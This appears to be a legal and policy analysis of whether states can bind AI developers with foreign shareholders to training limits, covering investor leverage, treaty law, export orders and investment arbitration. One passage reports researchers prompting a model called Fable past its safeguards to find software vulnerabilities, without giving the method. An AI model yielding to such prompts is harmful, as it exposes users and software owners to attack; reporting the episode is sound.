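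Amodei had an interest in persuading his staff, so his confidence that Anthropic would hold firm is weak evidence. His admission is stronger evidence because it weakened his own case. He also identified the source of investors' leverage, which is their ability to withhold the next payment. An investor cannot take back money it has already paid for shares and can only sell them to someone else.

That payment mattered a great deal to Anthropic at the time. In September 2025, two months after the message, Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion round, so a fund offering a few billion dollars would have supplied a large part of it. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, ten times the size of that round. The November listing and the private sale alongside it raised tens of billions more. Anthropic can now also sell new shares on the stock market, where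 one fund's refusal to buy would have little effect on the price.

Any single Gulf investor has much less leverage over Anthropic than when Amodei wrote, even though the company still has enormous bills to pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases by early November, nearly all for computing. Its cash in October covered about 15% of that sum. But the commitments are spread over about two decades, at an average of about $45 billion a year, and its third-quarter revenue was already $17 billion. If sales hold up, customers can pay most of the bill. Even if they don't, MGX's whole $49 billion fund would cover only about a year of it.

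A restraint commitment could restore some of that influence. Although a developer that may not train larger models needs fewer new chips, and so less new capital, it would still have to pay for the chips it had already ordered, and its revenue might stall as those payments came due. It would then need investors just when they had most reason to be angry about the limit. To keep foreign funds from gaining influence at that point, a government could let the developer postpone or cancel some of its purchase commitments, or lend to it directly.

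OpenAI now depends more on its backers. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so it has to find large private buyers. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes. SoftBank supplied $30 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026. It had paid all of its share by October, so SoftBank's leverage depends on whether OpenAI will need its money again.

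SoftBank has used this kind of leverage once in public. When it agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, it kept the right to cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish reorganising its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished in October. This is the clearest example at an American developer of a foreign shareholder asking for something and getting it, but OpenAI's managers wanted the reorganisation themselves and other investors had set similar conditions, so it is weaker evidence of SoftBank's influence than it appears. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had to accept the result, which left the foundation in control of the board. SoftBank's condition probably put pressure on the timetable, but it did not give SoftBank any power to direct what OpenAI builds.

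SoftBank also cannot threaten to stop funding OpenAI without putting itself at risk, because its own stake would lose much of its value if OpenAI ran out of money. MGX owns parts of three developers, so it has less to lose in any one of them. Its threat to walk away from one would be easier to believe, but it has less to offer than SoftBank.

This leverage works best on choices the company is free to make, such as where to build a data centre or whether to lobby against a bill, and less well against a legal order. GIC, MGX and Qatar's fund had all put money into Anthropic by June 2026, when the company obeyed the Commerce Department's letter within hours. One short episode cannot show what investors would do about a limit that lasted for years, when they would have time to press the company to sue or to interpret the limit as narrowly as possible.

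### Investors who want restraint

The arrangements that stop a foreign fund from pushing a developer forward also stop it from holding the developer back. Suppose Singapore joined an agreement on AI limits and told GIC and Temasek to vote for compliance at Anthropic. The founders could defeat the resolution with one share, even if every non-founder Class A holder voted with Singapore. At SpaceX, Musk could do the same with votes to spare. So when a shareholder state signs an agreement, its votes give a rival government little extra assurance.

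OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the foundation, can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the trust could replace four directors with more cautious ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that Anthropic leave release decisions to its board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

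Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. If that is right, the founders might accept a restraint commitment that also bound their competitors. Their control would then make the commitment easier for a government to carry out, because it would have to convince only a few people. If the founders resisted, no group of shareholders, foreign or American, could outvote them, and the government would have to rely on the law.

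## Can a state bind a firm whose owners are foreign?

A government's legal power over a company depends mainly on where the company is incorporated and where its people and machines are, and rarely on the nationality of its shareholders. In 2026, the United States gave an order to Anthropic, which has Gulf and Singaporean state investors, and China gave one about Manus, a start-up that an American company had bought outright. Both orders worked despite the foreign ownership, but neither government was acting to keep a promise to another state.

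### Territory and nationality

International law gives a state two main grounds for making rules that bind a company. It may regulate what anyone does on its territory and what its own nationals, including companies, do anywhere. Its power to enforce those rules is narrower. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power inside another state unless some rule permits it. The US government could therefore punish Anthropic at home for something its staff did in London, but American officials could not search the London office unless Britain agreed.

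A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The leading authority is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company was incorporated in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of Belgian investors, who by Belgium's account owned about 88% of the shares. The International Court rejected the case by fifteen votes to one. It reasoned that Spain's measures had affected the company, which was Canadian because it was incorporated under Canadian law and had its registered office in Canada. Belgium therefore had no right to bring a claim for it. Belgium could have sued over the shareholders' own rights, such as the right to vote at meetings, but it had not based its case on those.

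The judges reasoned in part that if every state whose nationals held shares could claim on a company's behalf, the competing claims would cause confusion and insecurity, particularly because the shares of international companies are widely scattered and often change hands. Under Belgium's theory, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Qatar could each bring a claim over the same American order to Anthropic.

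*Barcelona Traction* settled who may sue on a company's behalf, not who may regulate it. The US Supreme Court dealt with regulation in *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano* (1982), in which secretaries sued a New York company for discrimination. The company, wholly owned by a Japanese trading house, argued that a 1953 treaty entitled Japanese businesses to choose their own executives. The Court unanimously held that the company was American under the treaty because it was incorporated in New York, so the treaty did not exempt it from American discrimination law. SoftBank's 13% stake can hardly give OpenAI more protection than full Japanese ownership gave that company.

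A shareholder's own government may also give the company a contrary order. In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company wholly owned by a Houston firm, cited the ban as its reason for not delivering an order. A court in The Hague told it to deliver. The court reasoned that the company was Dutch, so the United States could not claim authority over it on the ground of nationality.

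Some rules depend on who controls a company, not just where it is incorporated. Under a rule the UN's International Law Commission proposed in 2006, a company counts as another state's national if foreigners control it, it has no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both seated in that other state. American sanctions freeze the property of any company in which sanctioned persons own half or more. Neither rule would release a frontier developer from its home state's authority. The first cannot apply to a company that does most of its work where it is incorporated, and the second gives a government extra power over a foreign-owned firm.

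A developer's place of incorporation does not always show which state can bind it. The parent companies of Tencent and ByteDance are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and ByteDance said in 2023 that global institutional investors, including the American firms Carlyle and General Atlantic, owned about 60% of it. ByteDance is still within the Chinese government's reach, because its main Chinese subsidiaries are Chinese companies and much of its staff and equipment is in China. In 2018 it closed Neihan Duanzi, a very popular joke-sharing app, when regulators ordered it to.

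### What a treaty requires of a state

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. If the United States promised by treaty to limit AI training, and an American court then struck down its order to a developer, the United States would be in breach. It could not cite the court's ruling, the lack of a statute or a shareholder's lawsuit in its defence.

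The United States was in a similar position when its president wanted to keep an international promise but lacked the means under domestic law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the country had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom American states had convicted without respecting their right to consular help. President Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction was binding domestic law, since Congress had not made it so. Texas executed José Medellín that August, although the United States was still bound internationally. The dispute did not involve foreign owners.

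A private firm's conduct does not normally count as the state's own. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state answers for its own organs, for bodies that exercise governmental authority, for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. Ownership alone is not enough, even when the state owns the whole company. A secret training run at Anthropic would therefore not count as an act of the United States unless officials had directed or adopted it, nor as an act of the United Arab Emirates merely because MGX owns shares.

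A state can still be at fault for failing to supervise a firm. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice about a mill on the river it shares with Uruguay. A Finnish company built and ran the mill through Uruguayan subsidiaries. The court held that Uruguay had to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly and monitor private as well as public operators. It found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and notify, but that Argentina had not proved a breach of Uruguay's duty to prevent pollution. Argentina brought its claim against Uruguay, where the mill stood, and did not need to involve Finland.

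Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets out what a government must do about private parties. Each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and must back the ban with criminal law. It must not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its own citizens abroad, but this duty does not cover companies. Each member sets up a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate and other members.

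Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to a chemical plant in Texas whether its shareholders are American or German. A similar article on AI would largely solve the problem that a state's promise does not by itself bind a private developer, but only once the state had passed the required law. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and international inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000.

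### Would a sovereign fund's immunity protect the firm?

State immunity generally prevents one country's courts from judging another state. A sovereign wealth fund may be able to invoke this immunity because it belongs to a state, but the firm it invests in cannot.

In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 covers a company only if it is an organ of a foreign state or if a foreign state owns most of its shares. It also excludes any company incorporated in the United States, so an American developer would have no immunity under the act even if Abu Dhabi owned all of it. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court narrowed the ownership test by requiring the state to own the majority directly rather than through another company.

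The fund's own immunity is limited too. American courts can hear a case against a foreign state over its commercial activity in the United States, and buying shares is a typical commercial activity. China used to give foreign states absolute immunity, but a law that took effect in January 2024 added a similar commercial exception. A Gulf fund with shares in a Chinese developer would therefore have much the same limited immunity there.

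Immunity could still be an obstacle if the home state wanted something from the fund itself, such as records kept in Abu Dhabi or money to pay a judgment. The rules on seizing a state's property are stricter than the rules on suing it. But an order to stop a training run goes to the developer, which has the computers and is not immune.

### The June order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities.

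The government seems to have tried persuasion first. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) relays an account by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company refused. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Lutnick's letter of 12 June threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). If these accounts are right, Anthropic refused the government's requests but complied within hours when ordered to do much the same thing.

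Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason but required a licence for every destination and every "foreign person".

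Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations treat a company as a foreign person if it is not incorporated in the United States. The regulations therefore classify companies much as the judges did in *Barcelona Traction*. Anthropic was American despite its Gulf and Singaporean shareholders. GIC was a foreign person, so Anthropic could not have let it use the models without a licence, but GIC's shares and votes were unaffected. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access. The company switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

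Lutnick lifted the order in two stages. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the company trained a new safety classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. He kept the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. The company had promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and significant computing power for testing.

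#### How strong was the legal basis?

Lutnick's main difficulty was that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce's export office concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it.

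Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because engineers can also work backwards from a program's machine-readable form to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving that form to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible. He thinks it fits best if Commerce controls the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or particular dangerous outputs. A ban on all foreign access is harder to justify because it depends on showing that the safeguards were inadequate.

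Four House members, two from each party, also objected to the procedure, asking in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

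A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

#### Did any foreign shareholder have a role?

Published accounts of the order do not mention any intervention by a foreign shareholder. Amazon, an American company, was the investor that mattered. Several news reports said that it took its findings to the White House, although Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon did not need shareholder votes to report a security flaw. It also sells rival models, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, so its stake in Anthropic did not give it a straightforward interest in keeping Fable online.

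The lack of reports about foreign funds is only moderate evidence that they did not get involved in the dispute. They might have called officials privately, and the controls ended before they had much time to organise. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, so investors of every nationality had the same reason to want a quick settlement.

OpenAI is a second, weaker example. The government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and OpenAI complied without a formal order. SoftBank then owned more than a tenth of OpenAI. Kessler later said that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which may explain why a request was enough.

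### China's order on Manus

Manus sells AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as market research and coding. It runs them on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier developer. Its case is useful because the company had tried to leave its home state altogether.

Manus's founders started the business in Wuhan and Beijing. In mid-2025 they moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, dissolved the original Chinese company and set up a new Cayman and Singapore holding structure, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026). Crellin explains in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) that the move let Manus avoid both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI and Chinese restrictions on sending technology and capital abroad. Meta bought Manus in December for about $2 billion and said that no Chinese ownership would remain.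 Under the test in *Barcelona Traction*, Manus was now a Singaporean company with an American owner.

China announced an investigation in January. In March, officials summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, and the authorities have since barred both from travelling abroad, according to Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, issued a one-sentence decision, without giving reasons, that prohibited the foreign acquisition and required the parties to withdraw from it.

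The agency acted under China's 2021 security review rules for foreign investment. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that the agency had never before used these rules to undo a completed deal. The law firm notes that the order named the Manus "project" and no particular company, apparently to look past the corporate structure to the underlying Chinese business. Export controls would have been less useful to the agency because they cannot reverse a purchase, and China's list of controlled technologies had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models.

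Where Manus was incorporated did not limit China's claim to authority over it. Morgan Lewis concludes that the agency looked at where engineers had developed the technology and gained their expertise, and at how the intellectual property had left the original Chinese company. A home state that took the same view of a frontier developer could argue that it still had authority over the firm even after the firm moved abroad.

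Enforcing such a claim is harder. Chinese officials could not seize Manus's servers in Singapore without Singapore's consent, so they needed leverage inside China. Two of the founders were there, and Meta had a business to protect, having earned about $18 billion from China in 2024. Morgan Lewis expects a case to be weaker where the founders have no personal ties to China and the buyer has no business there.

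Reversing Meta's purchase of Manus took months. In June, Tencent and other early backers were planning to buy Manus back at the price Meta had paid, according to Reuters' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*. On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again under its founders. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes its ownership as unresolved and mentions talks that could make Tencent the largest shareholder. If they did, Prosus, a foreign shareholder in Tencent, would acquire an indirect stake in Manus.

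#### Limits on American capital

China also moved to control who could buy into its developers. Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the planning agency and other regulators had told several private technology firms to reject American capital in funding rounds unless the government approved it. These firms included the large-model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun. Reuters first wrote that regulators had also "told" ByteDance about similar restrictions, then corrected this to say that they had "decided on" them.

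These reports rest on unnamed sources, and the instructions appear to be private guidance, so their legal force and exact terms are unclear. The instructions apply to new investment and reportedly do not require existing American shareholders to sell. The 2021 rules may give regulators a way to enforce the guidance. Under those rules, an investment that gives a foreigner "material influence" over a company may trigger a review, even without a change of control.

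### Orders that last days and limits that last years

The Manus case is strong evidence against the claim that foreign owners can put a firm beyond the law. Meta owned all of Manus, a far larger share than any foreign investor holds in a leading American developer, and China still made Meta give the company up. The June order suggests that small foreign stakes don't put a firm beyond the law either. But both governments were controlling what crossed their borders, whereas a restraint commitment would limit what a firm develops at home. Commerce restricted foreign access and China restricted foreign ownership, but neither told a company to stop developing AI domestically.

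For the United States, this is partly a gap in the law. American staff who train a model on American computers are not exporting anything, so the provisions that Lutnick cited would not support a general limit on training. Those provisions could slow a training run by keeping foreign researchers away from the weights, but Rozenshtein warns that this might also exclude people needed to fix safety problems. A general limit would need a different legal basis, preferably an act of Congress like the one that implements the chemical weapons treaty.

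A lasting limit would also have to survive in court. Anthropic had little reason to spend months suing over controls it could negotiate away in under three weeks, but a developer facing a five-year cap on its largest models would have strong reason to sue. The arguments about the June order's legal basis suggest how it might win. If the developer won, Article 27 would leave the United States in breach.

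Both orders also served the security interests of the government that gave them. American officials feared that China and other rivals would misuse Fable and Mythos, and Chinese officials feared losing technology to an American company. The speed of the orders is therefore strong evidence that each government can bind a firm, but little evidence that it would be willing to do so under a restraint commitment, when it would have to hold back developers it might prefer to see win. A government could also easily drop a promised limit that rested on a letter like Lutnick's, since Kessler said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments.

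None of these weaknesses comes from foreign ownership. A developer with only American shareholders could bring the same lawsuit and would benefit from the same gaps in the statute. Unlike American shareholders, however, some foreign shareholders may be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty.

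## Could foreign shareholders claim compensation for restraint?

Some foreign shareholders could try, but those with the largest known stakes have no treaty to sue under. The United States has agreed to arbitrate with investors from Singapore, South Korea and Oman, but not with those from the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Japan. A Singaporean or Korean claim over a general limit on AI training would probably fail. Even if it succeeded, the United States would have to pay compensation but could keep the limit.

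### How a claim works

A government consents in advance to investor-state arbitration in a treaty with the investor's home country. Without such a treaty, investors have to persuade their own government to take up their case, as the Belgian shareholders in *Barcelona Traction* did.

The investor first has to show that the treaty covers it. The investment chapter of the US–Korea free trade agreement, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Investment* (2023), covers companies from either country, including state enterprises. The investment chapter of the US–Singapore agreement, in *Investment* from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, covers privately and "governmentally owned" enterprises and the two governments themselves, so state ownership would not disqualify GIC or Temasek. The negotiators knew about such funds, because the competition chapter, in the World Trade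 Institute's *Singapore – United States FTA* (2003), names Temasek and mentions government enterprises that invest Singapore's reserves abroad. The investment chapter does not exclude them.

GIC might still have to choose its forum carefully. Many claims go to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, which hears disputes between a state and a national of another state, but not between two states. The United States could argue that GIC performs a government function when it manages Singapore's reserves, and so does not count as a national of another state. GIC could avoid that argument by using the arbitration rules of the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which the agreement also allows.

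Next, the investor needs a covered investment. Both agreements count shares as investments and set no minimum percentage. Under the Korea agreement, expected gains and opportunities for profit are not investments by themselves. Samsung could therefore claim as an owner of Anthropic shares, but not merely because it had hoped to sell Anthropic more memory chips.

The investor then has to prove that the government broke one of the treaty's rules. Three are relevant to AI restraint:

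- **Expropriation.** A government must pay compensation if it takes an investment. This covers outright seizure (direct expropriation) and measures that leave the owner with legal title but have an equivalent effect (indirect expropriation).
- **Fair and equitable treatment.** Both agreements limit this to the minimum standard that customary international law sets for the treatment of foreigners. A government would break it by, for example, denying an investor a fair hearing in court.
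- **Non-discrimination.** A government must not treat a covered investor worse than a domestic one in similar circumstances.

Both agreements also forbid certain conditions on investments, such as requirements to buy local goods or hand over technology, but a cap on training is not one of the forbidden conditions.

Finally, the investor must show that the breach caused its loss. Under both agreements, it must wait six months after the events before filing and give 90 days' notice. It must file within three years of learning of the breach and the loss, and give up its right to seek damages for the same measure in American courts. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides normally agree on a third.

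### Can a small shareholder claim for a fall in share value?

When a government harms a company, the company's shares usually lose value. Lawyers call the shareholders' loss "reflective" because it reflects the company's own. Domestic courts generally let only the company sue, because otherwise the company and its shareholders could both be compensated for the same loss, or shareholders could be paid ahead of the company's creditors.

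Investment tribunals have been much more generous. In 2011, India cancelled a contract under which Devas, an Indian start-up, would have leased satellite capacity from a state company. Deutsche Telekom, which indirectly owned about a fifth of Devas, claimed under a treaty between Germany and India. In 2020 a tribunal awarded it about $93 million plus interest for the lost value of its stake.

Under US treaties, an investor may claim for its own loss or on behalf of a local company that it owns or controls. No foreign shareholder controls Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, so foreign shareholders could claim only for their own losses. The United States has argued that such claims do not cover reflective loss, which is the loss a shareholder suffers because the company has been harmed. In *Kappes v. Guatemala* (2020), the tribunal rejected that reading of nearly identical wording in a Central American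 trade agreement, with one arbitrator dissenting. Tribunals do not have to follow each other's decisions, so GIC or Samsung could still lose on this point.

A small shareholder has already won under the Korea agreement. Mason, an American investment fund, owned about 2% of Samsung C&T when South Korean officials interfered in a vote on the company's merger in 2015. In 2024 a tribunal ordered South Korea to pay Mason about $32 million plus interest. But the merger terms had hurt shareholders directly by giving them too little for their shares, so the case shows that a 2% holder can claim, but not that it can recover for harm to the company.

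### Who has a treaty with the United States?

UNCTAD's *United States of America* lists American treaties and their status. Each "yes" in the table below means the agreement in force has an investment chapter that provides for arbitration.

| Holder | Developer | Arbitration against the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| GIC and Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic | Yes, since 2004 |
| Samsung and SK hynix, South Korea | Anthropic | Yes, since 2012 |
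| Oman Investment Authority | SpaceX (xAI) | Yes, since 2009 |
| MGX, UAE | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) | No |
| Mubadala, UAE | SpaceX (xAI) | No |
| Humain and Kingdom Holding, Saudi Arabia | SpaceX (xAI) | No |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic, SpaceX (xAI) | No |
| SoftBank, Japan | OpenAI | No |
| TSMC Partners, Taiwan | Anthropic | No |

The United States has signed framework agreements with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but these set up trade and investment talks and do not let investors sue. The US State Department's *Investment Climate Statements for 2019* (2019) noted that the United States had no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE, and UNCTAD's *United Arab Emirates* lists none signed since. Japanese investors would have gained access to investment arbitration under the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed in 2016 but never ratified. Taiwan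 does not appear in the International Trade Administration's *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, a list of American treaties in force.

Japan's government could also sue on SoftBank's behalf. The 1953 treaty at issue in *Sumitomo* requires compensation when either country takes the property of the other's nationals, and it lets either government bring disputes to the International Court of Justice. But Japan would have to decide that the money was worth a public lawsuit against its main military ally. It might also face the same objection as Belgium, that the harm was to the company and not to the shareholder's own rights.

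MGX could seek protection by moving its Anthropic shares to a Singaporean subsidiary. The Singapore agreement lets the United States deny its benefits to an outsider-owned company with no substantial business in Singapore. A subsidiary with a real business there might pass that test, but the timing of the move would matter too. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when it expected Australia to require plain cigarette packets, then sued under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights because the company had restructured when the dispute was already foreseeable. An investor that moved its shares after governments began negotiating limits on AI would face the same objection.

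France and China are more exposed to claims from Abu Dhabi than the United States is. The UAE has investment treaties in force with both countries and with Hong Kong. If France limited AI development, MGX might have a claim over its planned data-centre campus there. If China did, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority could try to claim over any MiniMax shares it still owned. However, China's treaty with the UAE dates from 1993, when China usually agreed to arbitrate only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation.

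### Would a limit on training be an expropriation?

An annex to the Korea agreement sets out how tribunals should identify an indirect expropriation. They must consider the measure's economic impact, how far it interferes with an investor's "distinct, reasonable investment-backed expectations", and its character, including its purpose. A fall in an investment's value does not by itself establish expropriation. Non-discriminatory regulation to protect public welfare, which under the annex includes safety, is not expropriation except in rare cases, such as when a measure is extremely severe or disproportionate. The United States and Singapore exchanged letters in 2003 that set out a similar test.

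A general limit on AI training would probably not entitle foreign shareholders to compensation. It would treat American and foreign shareholders alike, and its purpose would be safety. The developer would keep its existing models, customers and computers. Under the annex, investors have less reason to expect stable rules in a heavily regulated industry. An investor's best argument would therefore be that governments regulated AI only lightly when most of these funds invested. That argument is weaker for anyone who bought in the November listing, five months after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two models.

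*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* shows how a tribunal may treat a costly health measure. Uruguay allowed only one version of each cigarette brand and required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of the packet. Philip Morris sued in 2010 under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay and sought about $22 million. In 2016 the tribunal rejected all its claims and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. The tribunal accepted the rules as a valid use of the state's power to protect public health, and found that the company's business in Uruguay had kept enough of its value. One arbitrator disagreed about the single-version rule, which he considered arbitrary.

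The United States would have clearer treaty wording to rely on than Uruguay did, because the Swiss treaty had no annex on regulation. But its evidence might be weaker. The harm from smoking is beyond serious dispute, and the tribunal accepted that Uruguay could rely on the research behind the World Health Organization's tobacco convention instead of commissioning its own. Experts disagree far more about how dangerous larger AI models would be. An international agreement on AI limits, based on a shared scientific assessment, could help a government the way the tobacco convention helped Uruguay.

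A claim of unfair treatment would depend more on how the government acted. Amendments to the Korea agreement that took effect in 2019 make clear that a government does not breach the minimum standard merely by disappointing an investor's expectations. An investor would have a stronger claim if the United States singled out developers with foreign shareholders, went back on a specific written assurance, or denied the investor a fair hearing. A letter like Lutnick's, sent without notice on a contested legal basis, would give investors better grounds for complaint than an act of Congress that applied to every developer.

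### Security exceptions

Even if a limit would otherwise breach the treaty, the United States could rely on the exception for essential security. *The Evolution of the Essential Security Exception* (Mendenhall, 2012) reports that trade negotiators long avoided discussing this exception openly. In the Korea agreement, they were unusually explicit. Its exceptions chapter (International Trade Administration, *Exceptions*, 2023) lets each government apply measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A footnote adds that if a government invokes the exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". Samsung and SK hynix would therefore have great difficulty winning, even if the government's reasons were weak.

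In *Seda v. Colombia* (2024), a tribunal applied an identical footnote in the US agreement with Colombia. American investors had sued after Colombian prosecutors seized a property development over alleged links to drug trafficking. The tribunal upheld Colombia's security defence and dismissed the claims.

The Singapore agreement has the same main clause but not the footnote, as the full text in the OAS's *United States – Singapore Free Trade Agreement* shows. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* calls clauses of this type partly self-judging. The government decides whether its measure is necessary, but the tribunal can decide whether the interest at stake is a security interest. GIC could therefore argue that a limit on training served economic policy rather than security.

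World Trade Organization panels have reviewed security defences under a similar clause in the main treaty on trade in goods. Sekine (2023) describes a dispute over Russian transit restrictions as the first in which a panel clearly ruled on that clause. In December 2022, panels rejected American security defences for tariffs on steel and aluminium and for rules on labelling goods from Hong Kong. But the clause applies only in listed circumstances, such as war or an emergency in international relations. The Singapore clause has no such list, so a tribunal would have less to review if GIC brought a claim.

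The Devas dispute shows how unpredictable a security defence can be when a treaty leaves more of the judgment to the tribunal. Deutsche Telekom and a group of Mauritian shareholders brought separate cases over India's cancellation of the same contract. India told both tribunals that it needed the satellite frequencies for its armed forces. Deutsche Telekom's tribunal rejected the defence. The other accepted it for the 60% of the frequencies that India had reserved for military needs, but found India liable for the rest. Neither treaty had the words "it considers necessary", so the United States should have a stronger defence under a treaty that does.

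An investor could also argue that the exception permits the restriction but does not remove the duty to pay compensation. A legal opinion by the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law describes a case in which a tribunal found that a general exception applied but still held the government liable for compensation. The institute calls the decision controversial and is unsure whether it would apply under other treaties. *Seda* suggests that tribunals will not readily extend this reasoning to security clauses.

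The clause in both American agreements also covers measures that a government considers necessary to meet its obligations on international peace and security. The United States could also argue that a limit required by an AI treaty fits this wording. That argument would be new, because lawyers have mostly connected the wording with UN Security Council decisions.

### Vattenfall's payment from Germany

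Vattenfall, an energy company owned by the Swedish state, received compensation after Germany shut down its nuclear plants. In 2010, Germany extended the working lives of its reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it reversed that decision, closed eight reactors permanently and set deadlines for closing the other nine. Vattenfall wholly or partly owned two of the eight, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel.

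Vattenfall filed a claim at ICSID in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, seeking about €4.7 billion plus interest. It also complained to Germany's Constitutional Court, as did the German companies RWE and E.ON. In December 2016 the court upheld most of the phase-out law and ruled that it did not expropriate the companies. But it required compensation for some electricity they had been entitled to generate and no longer could, and for money they had spent in reliance on the 2010 extension.

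In March 2021, Germany and the companies settled all these disputes for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, the German company EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Vattenfall dropped its arbitration before the tribunal had ruled on whether Germany broke the treaty.

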